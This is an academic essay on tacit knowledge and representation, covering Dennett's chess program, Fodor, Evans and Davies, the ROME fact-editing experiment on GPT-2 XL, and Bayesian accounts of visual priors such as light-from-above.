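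CHESS does represent other things. Whenever the opponent has moved, another instruction makes it update its record of the position, and it uses this record to choose its next move. Cummins gives three conditions that anything must meet to count as a belief:

- It is a representation that exists in the system when the program runs.
- The system can use it as a premise in reasoning.
- The system can assess it in the light of evidence.

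The record of the position comes close to meeting all three conditions, but the queen instruction meets none. CHESS cannot use it to predict what an opponent with the same habit would do, and a hundred defeats would give CHESS no reason to doubt it. (A program that adjusted its own instructions after each defeat would be a harder case, but it still could not use its queen rule as a premise.) Cummins therefore concludes that executing a rule is not the same as believing it, and adds that knowing a rule is not enough to execute it.

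One objection is that the queen rule is in the machine, because an ordinary computer stores its programs on a disk. Cummins answers that the file represents the rule to the interpreter, the program that reads the file as data and carries out its instructions, and not to CHESS. The data for CHESS are positions on the board, and none of its instructions tells it to open the file. If engineers wired the same instructions into a circuit, the machine would keep the same records of the game and make the same moves without a file or an interpreter.

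The interpreter and CHESS run on the same hardware, however, and the computer as a whole seems to represent the queen rule explicitly, since the rule has a vehicle and the interpreter reads it. Cummins can accept this, because what is explicit depends on which process does the reading. The interpreter would run a payroll program in the same way, and makes no use of the fact that this rule is about chess. CHESS, the system that deals with queens, never reads the rule.

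Cummins is less convincing when he says that an instruction still counts as information in the system that executes it. If a disposition to bring out the queen is enough for CHESS to have the information that it should do so, then a rubber band has the information that it should stretch. His reason for treating CHESS differently seems to be that instructions are essential to explaining what it does. Without them its knowledge would never lead to action, and it would have no representations at all. This makes the instructions important, but it doesn't show that they have content.

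### Fodor's reply

Fodor took up the queen example in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he reduced his theory to two claims. The first is that to believe something is to have a mental symbol with that meaning in one's "belief box", shorthand for the causal role that beliefs play. The second is that a train of thought is a series of mental symbols, each causing the next. When someone thinks "It's going to rain; so I'll go indoors", a symbol meaning that it is going to rain causes one meaning that she will go indoors.

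Some beliefs do not fit the first claim as it stands. Dennett had pointed out that his readers already believed that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, although they had probably never thought about it. Fodor replied that such a belief requires only a disposition to produce the symbol. He saw that the chess program was a different problem, because it actually operates on its queen principle.

Fodor distinguished the rules of a mental process from the thoughts they operate on. He accepted the regress argument, so he did not require every rule to be explicit. But if a thought is an episode in a mental process, then a symbol must carry its content. Fodor's motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". A computer's program can be explicit but need not be, while its data must be. CHESS computes over positions on the board, so it must represent them explicitly. It would also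 represent the queen rule if consulting that rule were a step in its operations, but in Dennett's machine it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defends Fodor on the same grounds, and adds that people rarely consult rules of inference when they reason, so his theory does not require them to represent those rules either.

By Fodor's test, planets don't represent Kepler's laws because nothing in a planet consults them, which is a simpler reason than Chandler's. A division similar to Fodor's appears in machines that do no computing, such as an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. Ryder suggests that an orrery explicitly represents where Mercury is in its orbit, but only implicitly represents that Mercury moves faster than Venus, because this follows from how its gears work together and no separate part stands for the planets' relative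 speeds.

Fodor argues that the data must be explicit even if the rules need not be, because without symbols the mechanism would have nothing to work on. A symbol can affect a mechanism only through its vehicle, but Fodor points out that logic shows how a symbol's form can correspond to its meaning. A machine can derive P from a sentence of the form "P and Q" by copying whatever comes before the "and". The machine doesn't have to understand either part, and the result is true whenever the original sentence is. If thoughts are symbols, this explains how one thought can cause another that follows from it. Fodor called this the only available theory of mental processes that was not known to be false, so his argument would be much weaker if some other kind of mechanism could do the same thing.

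Fodor compares himself to a chemist, who says that water is H₂O even though the water in the Charles River contains much else. The comparison works only if Fodor has independent grounds for setting the queen rule aside, as the chemist has for calling the river impure. Otherwise he would be saving his theory by leaving out the awkward cases. The test of consultation provides such grounds, at least in a computer, where an engineer can check which steps occur. With people, the argument risks being circular. If a process counts as mental only when it consists of explicit symbols, no thought without a symbol could count against the theory. To test the theory, we would need some other sign that a thought had occurred, such as the person's report that the thought had just crossed her mind.

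Fodor's test can also give a different result from Cummins's. When an interpreter runs the version of CHESS that has the queen instruction, consulting the rule is a step in the computer's operations. Cummins attributes that step to the interpreter. Fodor could agree, since he also says that the step must be an episode in the machine's "mental life". But he would then have to explain which of a computer's steps belong to its mental life.

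### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett thinks the programmer's remark can be correct without an item inside the machine that matches it. He describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one would use the laws of physics to trace the effects of each input through the circuits, which would be hopelessly laborious. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that the machine works as designed. Even in the 1970s, the best chess programs were too complicated for this. An opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and goals and working out its most reasonable move.

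The intentional stance can account for a machine's errors, because the predictor can ascribe false beliefs to the machine. Someone who expected the rival program to play the best opening moves would be wrong about how it would move its queen. The programmer instead ascribed a mistaken belief to the program and expected it to act on that belief.

Dennett supports his view with two imaginary robots. A woman called Mary has a certain belief, and engineers build a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes match hers as closely as anyone could wish. They then build Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes differently. Sally may be slower than Mary or make different slips, but ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots predicts Sally's actions as well as Ruth's. Dennett concludes that all three have the belief. The example shows that believers can have different inner processes,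 but not that a believer can do without symbols, because Sally might store the same content in another notation. Ryder describes a more radical possibility that Dennett's view allows, in which the dog that responds to "walkies" is in a different internal condition each time but still believes each time that it is about to go for a walk.

Dennett allowed that there might be sentences in the brain, and even that cognition might be impossible without them. But he objected that Fodor had made them part of what it is to have a belief, when they could at most be part of what causes believers to behave as they do. He saw no reason to expect formulas of probability theory inside hamsters, even if hamsters turned out to make decisions as the theory recommends.

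Dennett (1988) returned to the dispute in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*. Everyone agrees that people can't manage without talk of beliefs and desires, but he found no argument from this to the conclusion that there are inner states that match such talk. He compared beliefs to genes. Biologists made great progress by supposing that each gene of classical genetics was a definite stretch of DNA. As they learned more about the mechanisms, they found mismatches serious enough to suggest that, strictly speaking, there are no such genes. He thought Fodor's theory might be just as fruitful without being true.

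### What decides between them

Experiments can settle the part of the disagreement that is about how a particular machine works. If CHESS keeps its queen at home against opponents who leave its knights alone, the habit depends on the surroundings. If it stops bringing the queen out when the programmer lowers the reward for aggression, the cause is the order of its search. If it stops when she deletes a single instruction, it was executing a rule, and if it stops when she erases an item from its memory in the middle of a game, it had an explicit goal. The remark that CHESS thinks it should get its queen out early fits all four machines, so a programmer could not use it to work out what to repair, although it is enough for an opponent who wants to win.

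The rest of the disagreement is about what it takes to have a belief, and here the queen example supports Dennett less than he supposed. If CHESS thought that queens should come out early, we would expect it to prepare for early queen moves by its opponents, to recommend them when analysing other people's games, and perhaps to change its mind after enough defeats. It does none of this. We can predict its play just as well by saying that it tends to bring its queen out early as by saying that it thinks it should. By Dennett's own standard, there is little reason to credit it with a belief, so the example does not show that there can be beliefs without inner symbols.

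A better counterexample to Fodor would be a system that used the idea in all these ways without any internal structure that carried that content. Dennett would say that such a system had the belief. Cummins would have to deny it, because he holds that a system must contain a representation to have a belief. Fodor's theory depends on there being no such system, at least where the belief is an active part of its thinking. We cannot tell from the chess program whether he is right. Ryder proposes that we settle such questions by finding out how much internal structure a system has.

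A driver may keep further back from lorries than from cars without ever having thought about it. If she also warns a learner about lorries and takes them into account when she plans a route, that is enough for Dennett to say that she believes they are dangerous to follow. Fodor would add that something in her brain carries the content of this belief whenever it enters into her reasoning, but the way she drives cannot show whether he is right.

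## Tacit knowledge as a shared cause of behaviour

Grammar raises the same problem as the driver's belief about lorries. Nearly all English speakers can tell that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and that "dog the cat chased the" isn't, but hardly any can state the rules that separate the two. Quine accepted that speakers must have some general habit of building sentences, because they have not learned each sentence separately. He disagreed with Chomsky about whether, when two grammars both fit everything a speaker says, one of them could be the grammar she unconsciously follows.

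A linguist may have good practical reasons to prefer one grammar. For example, dividing sentences into phrases in a certain way may make it easier for her to write rules for building longer sentences. Quine thought this a strong argument for dividing sentences into phrases, but it concerns what is useful to the linguist and implies nothing about her speakers. He also wondered whether two people who accept the same sentences must have the same unconscious rules.

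The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) that we decide between such sets of rules by looking at what causes the behaviour. On his view, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if a single state inside her causes all the behaviour the rule covers. This is much stricter than Dennett's use of "tacit" for any know-how built into a system's workings.

### Twenty words and a hundred sentences

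Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If a refers to John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of this language. One simply lists the meanings of the sentences, and so has a hundred axioms. The other has twenty-one:

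- Ten axioms say what each name refers to.
- Ten axioms say what each predicate is true of.
- One axiom says that a sentence is true if the predicate is true of whatever the name refers to.

The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so anyone who understands the whole language fits both. Evans held that they still differ in what they imply about her internal states. If she tacitly knows the theory with axioms for words, she has twenty states, one for each word. Two of these states help cause her response to any given sentence, and each helps cause her responses to ten sentences. If she tacitly knows the list, she has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence.

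Suppose a teacher explains only the nineteen sentences that contain a or F. These include all twenty words, so a learner with a state for each word should understand the other eighty-one sentences without more teaching. A learner with a state for each sentence understands only the nineteen and has to learn the rest one at a time.

The two speakers should also forget differently. Damage to the state for a should take away all ten sentences that contain a and leave the other ninety intact. The speaker with a hundred states would lose those ten sentences only if ten separate states failed. If ten of her states failed at random, the chance that the lost sentences would all share a word is about 1 in 870 billion. But the failures might not be random, since her brain might keep the states for sentences about John close together, so that one injury destroyed them all. Evidence about learning can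 still help to tell the speakers apart, because keeping old sentences close together would not by itself enable her to understand a new one.

Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would settle the matter. Wright thinks the evidence about learning and loss comes first, because we would use it to decide which account of the brain to accept. Either way, Quine can be answered in principle, because two theories can agree about every sentence and still differ in what they predict about how people acquire and lose the language.

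### What the axioms add

Wright doubts that such evidence would favour axioms about words. Someone could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add notes, such as that a single brain state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences containing "a". The list and its notes would describe the same causes as the axioms without specifying what any word means.

One reply is to consider what happens when the speaker discovers that a refers to Harry, not John. If one state is responsible for all ten sentences, they should change together, and each should now be about Harry. From the note on the list, we can predict that the ten sentences will change together, but not that they will all be about the same new person. To predict that, we have to specify what the state contributes to each sentence, and the obvious way is to say whom a refers to.

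Wright's next objection is harder to meet. The theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only twenty states, one for each word and none for the rule of combination. Evans defined tacit knowledge of a name as a state that disposes the speaker to understand any sentence in which the name occurs with a predicate she knows. Anyone with such states for all twenty words can already combine them, so there is no further state for the last axiom to describe. But without that axiom the theory would not give the meaning of any sentence. Evans could say that the rule of combination is the way the twenty states work together, as the relative speeds of the planets in an orrery come from how its gears mesh. He would then have to give up the idea that every axiom describes a state of its own.

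The definitions are also circular. Evans defines knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names. Wright grants that our ordinary idea of understanding a word is circular in this way, but he thinks a definition that is supposed to identify a particular disposition should not be. The circularity is less of a problem for the tests, because we can describe the expected patterns of learning and loss across the hundred sentences without first deciding what it is to know any one word.

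Wright himself proposes treating speakers as we might treat homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home, we could write a program that takes in what the bird can sense and outputs a flight direction, and then investigate whether the bird's nervous system carries out something like it. We would not conclude that the pigeon believes the program, and Wright sees no reason why each line of the program should correspond to exactly one state of the bird. His proposal is more flexible than Evans's account, but Wright admits that it depends on an explanation of what it is for a system to "embody" information, which he does not have.

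### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a general test in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990). Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates his three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin":

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. The network meets this condition because its inputs and outputs are words.
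- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, they must have a common cause inside the system. One mechanism should produce "Paris" for every prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, whether the sentence to be completed concerns a city's best-known sight or where a visitor should go to see the tower.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that follow the pattern must share a property that brings this mechanism into play. Davies uses "syntactic" for the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, and not for grammar.

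The first condition explains why planets do not tacitly know Kepler's laws, since their positions do not stand for anything. The second excludes a network that has memorised a separate answer for each prompt. That network might give the same answers as one with a shared mechanism, but an experimenter could tell the two apart by altering them. Changing the shared mechanism so that it produces "Berlin" would change the answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised link would affect only one prompt.

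Testing a network on new inputs is less informative. Budding describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might tell them apart by whether their ears are pointed or floppy, or by whether their pupils are slit or round. An experimenter could show it a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils to find out which rule describes its behaviour. But she still would not know whether one mechanism was responsible for all the cases the rule covers.

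Davies sees the third condition as a consequence of the second. If one lock opens for many keys, the keys must have something in common, such as the shape of their teeth. If one mechanism handles every input about coffee, those inputs must share a property that the mechanism responds to. In a program that manipulates symbols, that property might be the symbol COFFEE, which is the same wherever it occurs. Davies argued that inputs to neural networks with distributed representation share no such property. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", and no single pattern is common to all the inputs that contain the word. Without a shared property, nothing makes the inputs engage the same mechanism, so he concluded that such networks do not tacitly know rules.

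A network might behave much as a rule describes without having the rule in any form. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents this as the standard connectionist view and traces it to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. On this view, a traditional theory of what speakers know describes an idealised part of what the network does, but tacit knowledge of the theory does not help explain how the network does it.

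Budding thinks that Davies's condition for tacit knowledge is too strict. Language models turn each word of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have similar vectors, provided that this similarity causes the network to process them in the same way. Her main evidence for this causal link comes from an experiment that changed individual facts stored in a language model.

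### Editing a stored fact

The experiment is several years old, and its models are tiny and weak by current standards. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Such a model has a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector for every token. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately.

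To find where the model stored a fact, they ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value in the first run. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that vector was important for producing the answer.

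Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the contributions of the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered up to 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored vectors in the lowest layers but kept the feed-forward blocks in their noisy state, the restoration had almost no effect. They suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a pattern that identifies the subject and output what the model has learned about it.

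They tested this by trying to overwrite facts, with a method they named Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats one matrix of weights in a feed-forward block as a memory that returns a "value" for each "key". An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key for the subject. The pattern at the last token of "Space Needle" varies with the words before it, so the method averages the pattern over fifty short random openings.
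2. Search for a value that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key now produces the new value, with as little disturbance as possible to what other keys produce.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 7,500 false statements. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tested whether the edit carried over to rewordings of the statement, and whether it left the old answer in place for similar subjects for which that answer was true. For example, an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris should not change where it places other Seattle landmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct results in GPT-2 XL, including results for two versions of fine-tuning, which is further training on the new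 statement.

| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to many subjects that should have kept the old one. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes often failed to carry the new answer over to other wordings. ROME largely avoided both problems, and it did about as well on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

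Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that the edited block is a common cause in Davies's sense. She says the scores for other wordings and for similar subjects would both be 100% if the model were systematic for all inputs. But the unedited model scored only 78.1% on similar subjects, because it did not know all the facts. The edit lowered this score by 2.7 points, so most of the shortfall from 100% is unrelated to whether the edited mechanism also handles other subjects.

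### What a successful edit shows

If the experiment had located the facts, edits should work best where the tracing had found them. Meng and colleagues reported a good match, with edits working best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers. Edits carried over best to other wordings at layer 18, close to the peak that tracing had found at layer 15. Later work weakened the conclusion that the experiment had located the facts. Budding reports that Hase and colleagues reproduced the results in 2023 but found that edits in other places worked about as well. They concluded that tracing a fact to a block does not always show which block is best to edit.

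The way the method works makes this less surprising. ROME can make any matrix produce a chosen value for a chosen key, whatever the matrix stored before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it, layer by layer, to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model with a different design. A successful edit shows that the processing of differently worded prompts passes through a common point, where a change can alter the answer to all of them, but it does not show that the old fact was stored there.

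The tracing experiment has a similar weakness. The noise made it hard for the model to tell which subject the prompt was about. Restoring a later vector may have helped because the vector identified the Space Needle, even if the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle came from somewhere else. The test with the feed-forward blocks held in their noisy state shows that those blocks are necessary, but not how the work is divided among them. Budding allows that a common cause might be spread over several layers, and that several layers of a network often do similar jobs. A cause spread out in this way would fit Wright's proposal better than Evans's, because Wright's does not require one state for each piece of information.

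It is also unclear how far an edit reaches beyond rewordings of the new fact. A person who came to believe that Pierre Curie worked in medicine would revise other beliefs too. After Meng and colleagues made this edit to GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The remark about Lister suggests that the edit affected more than the answer to one question. But the claim about the vaccine does not follow from Curie being a doctor, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. These passages are therefore weak evidence that the model infers what follows from the new fact, since it may only be producing text that goes with the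 word "medicine".

Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Davies's second condition always concerns a particular pattern of inputs and outputs, and a system can meet it for one pattern but not another. GPT-2 XL may have a common cause for its responses to all the prompts that name the Space Needle and ask where it is, but it does not have one for its responses to all the prompts related to that fact.

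Even the favourable result is more modest than what Evans described. The speaker of his toy language has a state for *a* that contributes to ten sentences with different meanings, so she can understand new ones. In Budding's example, the common cause produces one fact in many wordings. A model could have a separate cause for every fact it stores, much as the speaker who learned the list has a separate state for every sentence. The model would meet Davies's condition for each fact, but we would have no evidence that it recombines parts to produce new facts.

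### Whether nearness is enough

The editing experiment is a less direct test than Budding suggests of whether nearness between vectors can replace a shared property, because the reworded prompts keep the subject's name. In the models that Meng and colleagues studied, the first vector for a token depends only on the token and, in GPT-2 XL, its position in the text. The name "Eiffel Tower" therefore starts with almost the same vectors in every prompt that contains it. At this stage the network comes close to meeting Davies's original condition, without any appeal to similar meanings. A better test of Budding's weaker condition would use descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair".

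Davies's worry applies to the later layers. By the middle of the network, the vector for "Tower" has absorbed information from the words before it, which is why ROME has to average over many openings to find a key. No one pattern is common to all the prompts, yet a single edit affects nearly all of them. The algebra of the method explains how. Let k* be the averaged key, v* the new value, and k the key that some other prompt produces. After the edit,

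new output for k = old output for k + s × (v* − old output for k*)

where s measures how much k overlaps with k*, on a scale where k* itself scores 1. The edit replaces the old output for k* with v*, since s is then 1. It has no effect on a key for which s is 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Eiffel Tower" in an unfamiliar context produces a key with an overlap of 0.9, and "Louvre" produces one with an overlap of 0.1. The first prompt gets nine-tenths of the change, which may be enough to make the model answer "Rome". The second gets a tenth of it, which is probably too little to move the Louvre.

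Patterns that differ in many other ways can all have a high overlap with k*. The prompts can therefore share the property of high overlap without sharing a pattern, and this property determines how the edited matrix treats them. This suggests that Davies was too quick to infer that prompts with no shared pattern have no shared property. If so, Budding may not need to weaken Davies's condition. She could say that language models meet it in a way he overlooked.

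But the mechanism has to respond to a property that separates the cases it should handle from those it should not, and general similarity of meaning is not enough. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so a network trained on text tends to give them similar vectors, but it would make bad mistakes if it always treated them alike. Most similar subjects kept their old answers after the edit, which suggests that their keys differ enough for the mechanism to separate them from the edited subject. But k* and its direction are part of the edit, so the edit's success does not show whether the unedited model relied on a similar overlap to retrieve "Paris".

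### Whether it is knowledge

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Wright reports his example of a rat that has eaten something poisonous and now avoids it. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and that it now stays away. A person with the same belief could do many things besides avoid the food. She could keep her family from eating it, feed it to them, take a little more each day to build up a tolerance, or take a large dose to kill herself. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants, so her belief can serve many different projects.

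Like the rat's state, the speaker's state for the name "a" has only one effect. It leads her to form beliefs about what sentences containing "a" mean. Wright asks what desire makes her use the state this way, and what else she might do with it if she wanted something different, and he can find no answer. By contrast, she can use her knowledge of what a whole sentence means to tell the truth, to lie or to decide to keep quiet.

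The philosopher John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright replies that the number of uses is not the issue. How someone uses her knowledge of the plot depends on her other beliefs and desires. For example, she might help a friend with an essay or spoil the ending for someone she dislikes.

Wright also considers whether speakers might have unconscious intentions to follow the axioms. Intentions may seem better suited to a single purpose, since the intention to avoid a food leads mainly to avoiding it. But a person can try to carry out an intention and fail, or find another way when the first is blocked, and it is hard to see what either would involve with an axiom about a name.

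Some philosophers defend the idea that a person can believe something for one purpose only. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, discusses proposals on which someone might believe one thing for the purpose of guiding her vision and the opposite for more general purposes. A defender of unconscious linguistic beliefs could likewise say that the speaker believes the axioms for the purpose of understanding sentences. But having a concept seems to require being able to use it in many different thoughts, as Evans also held, and a belief that can be used for only one purpose does not meet this requirement. Drayson contrasts these proposals with the sub-personal approach, on which the part that has the content need not be rational or possess concepts. Evans's twenty states fit the sub-personal approach much better. To say that the speaker tacitly knows what "a" refers to is then only to describe the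 causes of her understanding.

Budding keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies and some AI researchers use it, and sets aside whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense. A fact stored in a language model is a better candidate for that stronger sense than one of Evans's axioms, because the model could use the location of the Space Needle to answer a question, plan a journey or write a convincing lie, depending on the rest of the prompt. But the state that ROME changes is much narrower than a person's belief. Someone who became convinced that the Space Needle was in Paris would probably mention it when a friend asked about landmarks in Paris, whereas the model would need a second edit to do so.

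## What vision assumes without representing it

Psychologists describe vision much as linguists describe grammar. A speaker follows rules she can't state, and her visual system relies on general facts she may never have thought about, for example that light usually comes from above. Vision works well because these facts mostly hold. It is less clear whether anything in the visual system represents them.

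### One image, many scenes

The light that reaches the eye does not determine what is in front of it. As Noe and Thompson point out, a table's image on the retina may not show whether the table is large and far away or small and nearby. A table one metre high and five metres away fills the same angle as one two metres high and ten metres away. Brightness is ambiguous too, because the light a surface sends to the eye is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. A pale surface that reflects 80% of 100 units of light and a dark one that reflects 20% of 400 units both send back 80 units.

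In vision science, the inverse problem is the task of working back from the image to the scene. The psychologist James Gibson thought vision scientists exaggerated it, because an animal that moves around gets far more information from the light than a still image contains. But where the light does fit several scenes, something else has to favour one of them.

A flat disc that shades from white at the top to black at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. People normally see a bump, and when they turn the page upside down they see a hollow. According to Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the usual explanation, which goes back to 1786, is that the visual system somehow "assumes" that light comes from overhead.

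*Where is the light?* (2009) reports that each person has their own preferred lighting direction, which tends to be above and to the left. In *Gravity-dependent change in the 'light-from-above' prior*, Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018) used a robot arm to place seven men in different positions, including on their backs, and found that the preferred direction depended partly on how they lay relative to gravity. In the assumption that light comes from above, then, "above" depends partly on gravity and not only on which way is up in the image.

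Motion provides another case. In *The Interpretation of Visual Motion* (1979), the computer scientist Shimon Ullman described a display of dots that move as if they were on the surfaces of two transparent cylinders, one turning inside the other. Any single frame looks like a random scatter, but people see the cylinders once the dots move. Each frame gives a dot's horizontal and vertical position but not its depth, so the same frames would fit countless scenes in which the dots move independently.

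Ullman proved that the ambiguity almost disappears if the points belong to a rigid body. Three different views of four points that don't all lie in one plane are then enough to fix the shape they form, except that the views also fit its mirror image in depth. (He ignored perspective, as if the viewer were very far away.) Counting makes the result plausible. Treat one point as fixed and measure the others from it:

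- The first view gives the positions of the other three points across and up the screen, which leaves three unknown depths.
- The body has rotated by an unknown amount in each of the two later views. It takes three numbers to describe a rotation, so that adds six unknowns, for a total of nine.
- Each later view gives two coordinates for each of the three points, which makes twelve equations.

Without rigidity, every point would have a new unknown depth in every view, and no equation would connect these depths. Assuming rigidity gives more equations than unknowns, so points that moved independently would almost never fit a rigid shape. Ullman proposed that when a rigid body does fit the views, the visual system interprets them as showing that body. This interpretation is usually right, but it was wrong for his display, where the dots were all on a flat screen and nothing was rotating.

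### A premise or a bias

In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is unconscious inference. The psychologist Richard Gregory later compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses about what causes the light at the eye, and Irvin Rock argued that the visual system reasons from the image with the help of stored assumptions. For the shaded disc, the reasoning might go like this:

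1. This surface is brighter at the top.
2. A surface is brighter where it faces the light.
3. Light comes from above.
4. So the top of this surface faces upwards, as the top of a bump does.

The argument is good, but writing it out does not show that the visual system has a vehicle for each line. A chess program can execute a rule that it does not represent, and every reasoner must take some steps without a stated rule, as the regress argument shows. A circuit that went straight from "brighter at the top" to "bump" would produce the same experience as one that stored and consulted line 3. Similarly, a circuit could solve Ullman's equations without containing a statement that bodies are rigid.

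In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that perception represents the world but denies that it represents such principles. His "Origins of Perception" (Portuguese translation, 2026) holds that representing is part of what it is to be a perceptual state. The principles describe how the visual system forms these states and moves between them. When states that represent moving points lead to one that represents a turning cylinder, the rigidity principle describes the change but is not the content of any state. According to *Reflecting Nature*, Burge holds that the principles fit the world so well because perceptual processes evolved in an environment where the corresponding regularities held, and came to mirror those regularities.

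Nico Orlandi's book *The Innocent Eye* (2014) argues that the final percept is a representation, but that nothing between the retina and that percept is. Rescorla's review of the book explains the idea with a smoke detector. An optical detector works because smoke particles deflect light, and its design reflects this fact, but saying that the detector represents the fact adds nothing to the explanation. On Orlandi's view, evolution and experience have similarly wired the visual system to suit a world where light comes from above, without the system having to represent that fact.

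In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi calls such assumptions biases and compares them to valves, which make some results more likely than others. A representation has to guide what a creature does, be capable of error and be somewhat independent of what is currently affecting the senses. The experience of a bump meets these conditions, since someone may reach for the bump even though the page is flat. According to Orlandi, states early in the visual system merely track the light, and the assumptions are not even states of that kind.

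Orlandi gives several reasons for thinking that the assumptions are not premises. People can usually use what they assume in many kinds of thinking, but only vision uses the assumption about light. Contrary evidence also has little effect on what people see. Someone who knows that the page is flat still sees a bump, just as people can remain prejudiced after hearing a good argument against their prejudice. These are good reasons to deny that the person believes the assumption, but Helmholtz's followers can agree. They attribute the inference to the person's visual system, whose premises may be unavailable to the person's other thinking.

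Orlandi's other reason, which bears more directly on the visual system, is that a premise can combine with different premises to support different conclusions, whereas a bias only pushes the system towards one result. If the assumption about light works only as a bias, it is not a premise. But it would look much more like a premise if the visual system used it to work out both the shape of a surface and how dark its material is.

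Another argument in Orlandi's book is that the assumptions are redundant. On this view, vision favours overhead light because light usually does come from overhead, and that fact can explain what people see without the assumption. Researchers in natural scene statistics do something similar. They measure large collections of photographs to find out what usually causes a given pattern of light, and then predict what people will see when they look at that pattern. Orlandi uses their work to explain why a grey patch looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. Bright surroundings usually go with bright light, and under bright light a surface that sends as little light to the eye as the patch does must be dark.

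Rescorla replies that explaining a cause does not make it irrelevant. The masses of nearby bodies explain the force on a planet, and the force still explains the planet's acceleration. This seems a decisive reason not to leave the assumption out of the explanation. A person in a cellar whose only lamp stands on the floor will still tend to see the disc as a bump, so the sunlight outside must affect her through some lasting trace in her visual system. Orlandi can accept this, because the visual system's wiring counts as such a trace. But then the redundancy argument does not help decide whether the trace has content.

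### Prior probabilities

Since the 1990s, many psychologists have replaced talk of assumptions with probabilities. In a Bayesian model, the visual system begins with a prior probability for each possible scene, before it takes the image into account. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability that a given scene would produce the image. It combines them by Bayes's rule:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

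Suppose, with invented numbers, that light comes from above with a prior probability of 0.9 and from below with a prior probability of 0.1, and that bumps and hollows are equally common under either lighting. The prior probability is 0.45 for a bump lit from above and 0.05 for a hollow lit from below. Both would produce the shaded disc equally well, so the likelihoods cancel. The probability of a bump, given the image, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

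The models do more than restate the old assumptions, because they predict how strongly an assumption should affect what people see. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* gives the example of a model of seen motion by Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), whose prior favours slow speeds. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero and the measurement of speed is subject to random error. If the prior has a spread (standard deviation) of p and the error a spread of m, the best estimate is

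estimated speed = measured speed × p² / (p² + m²)

Suppose the measured speed is 10 metres per second and p is 10. With a sharp image, m might be 5, which gives an estimate of 8 metres per second. With a faint image, m might be 10, which lowers the estimate to 5. Faint objects do seem to move more slowly than distinct ones, and the model also explains several other illusions that researchers had explained separately.

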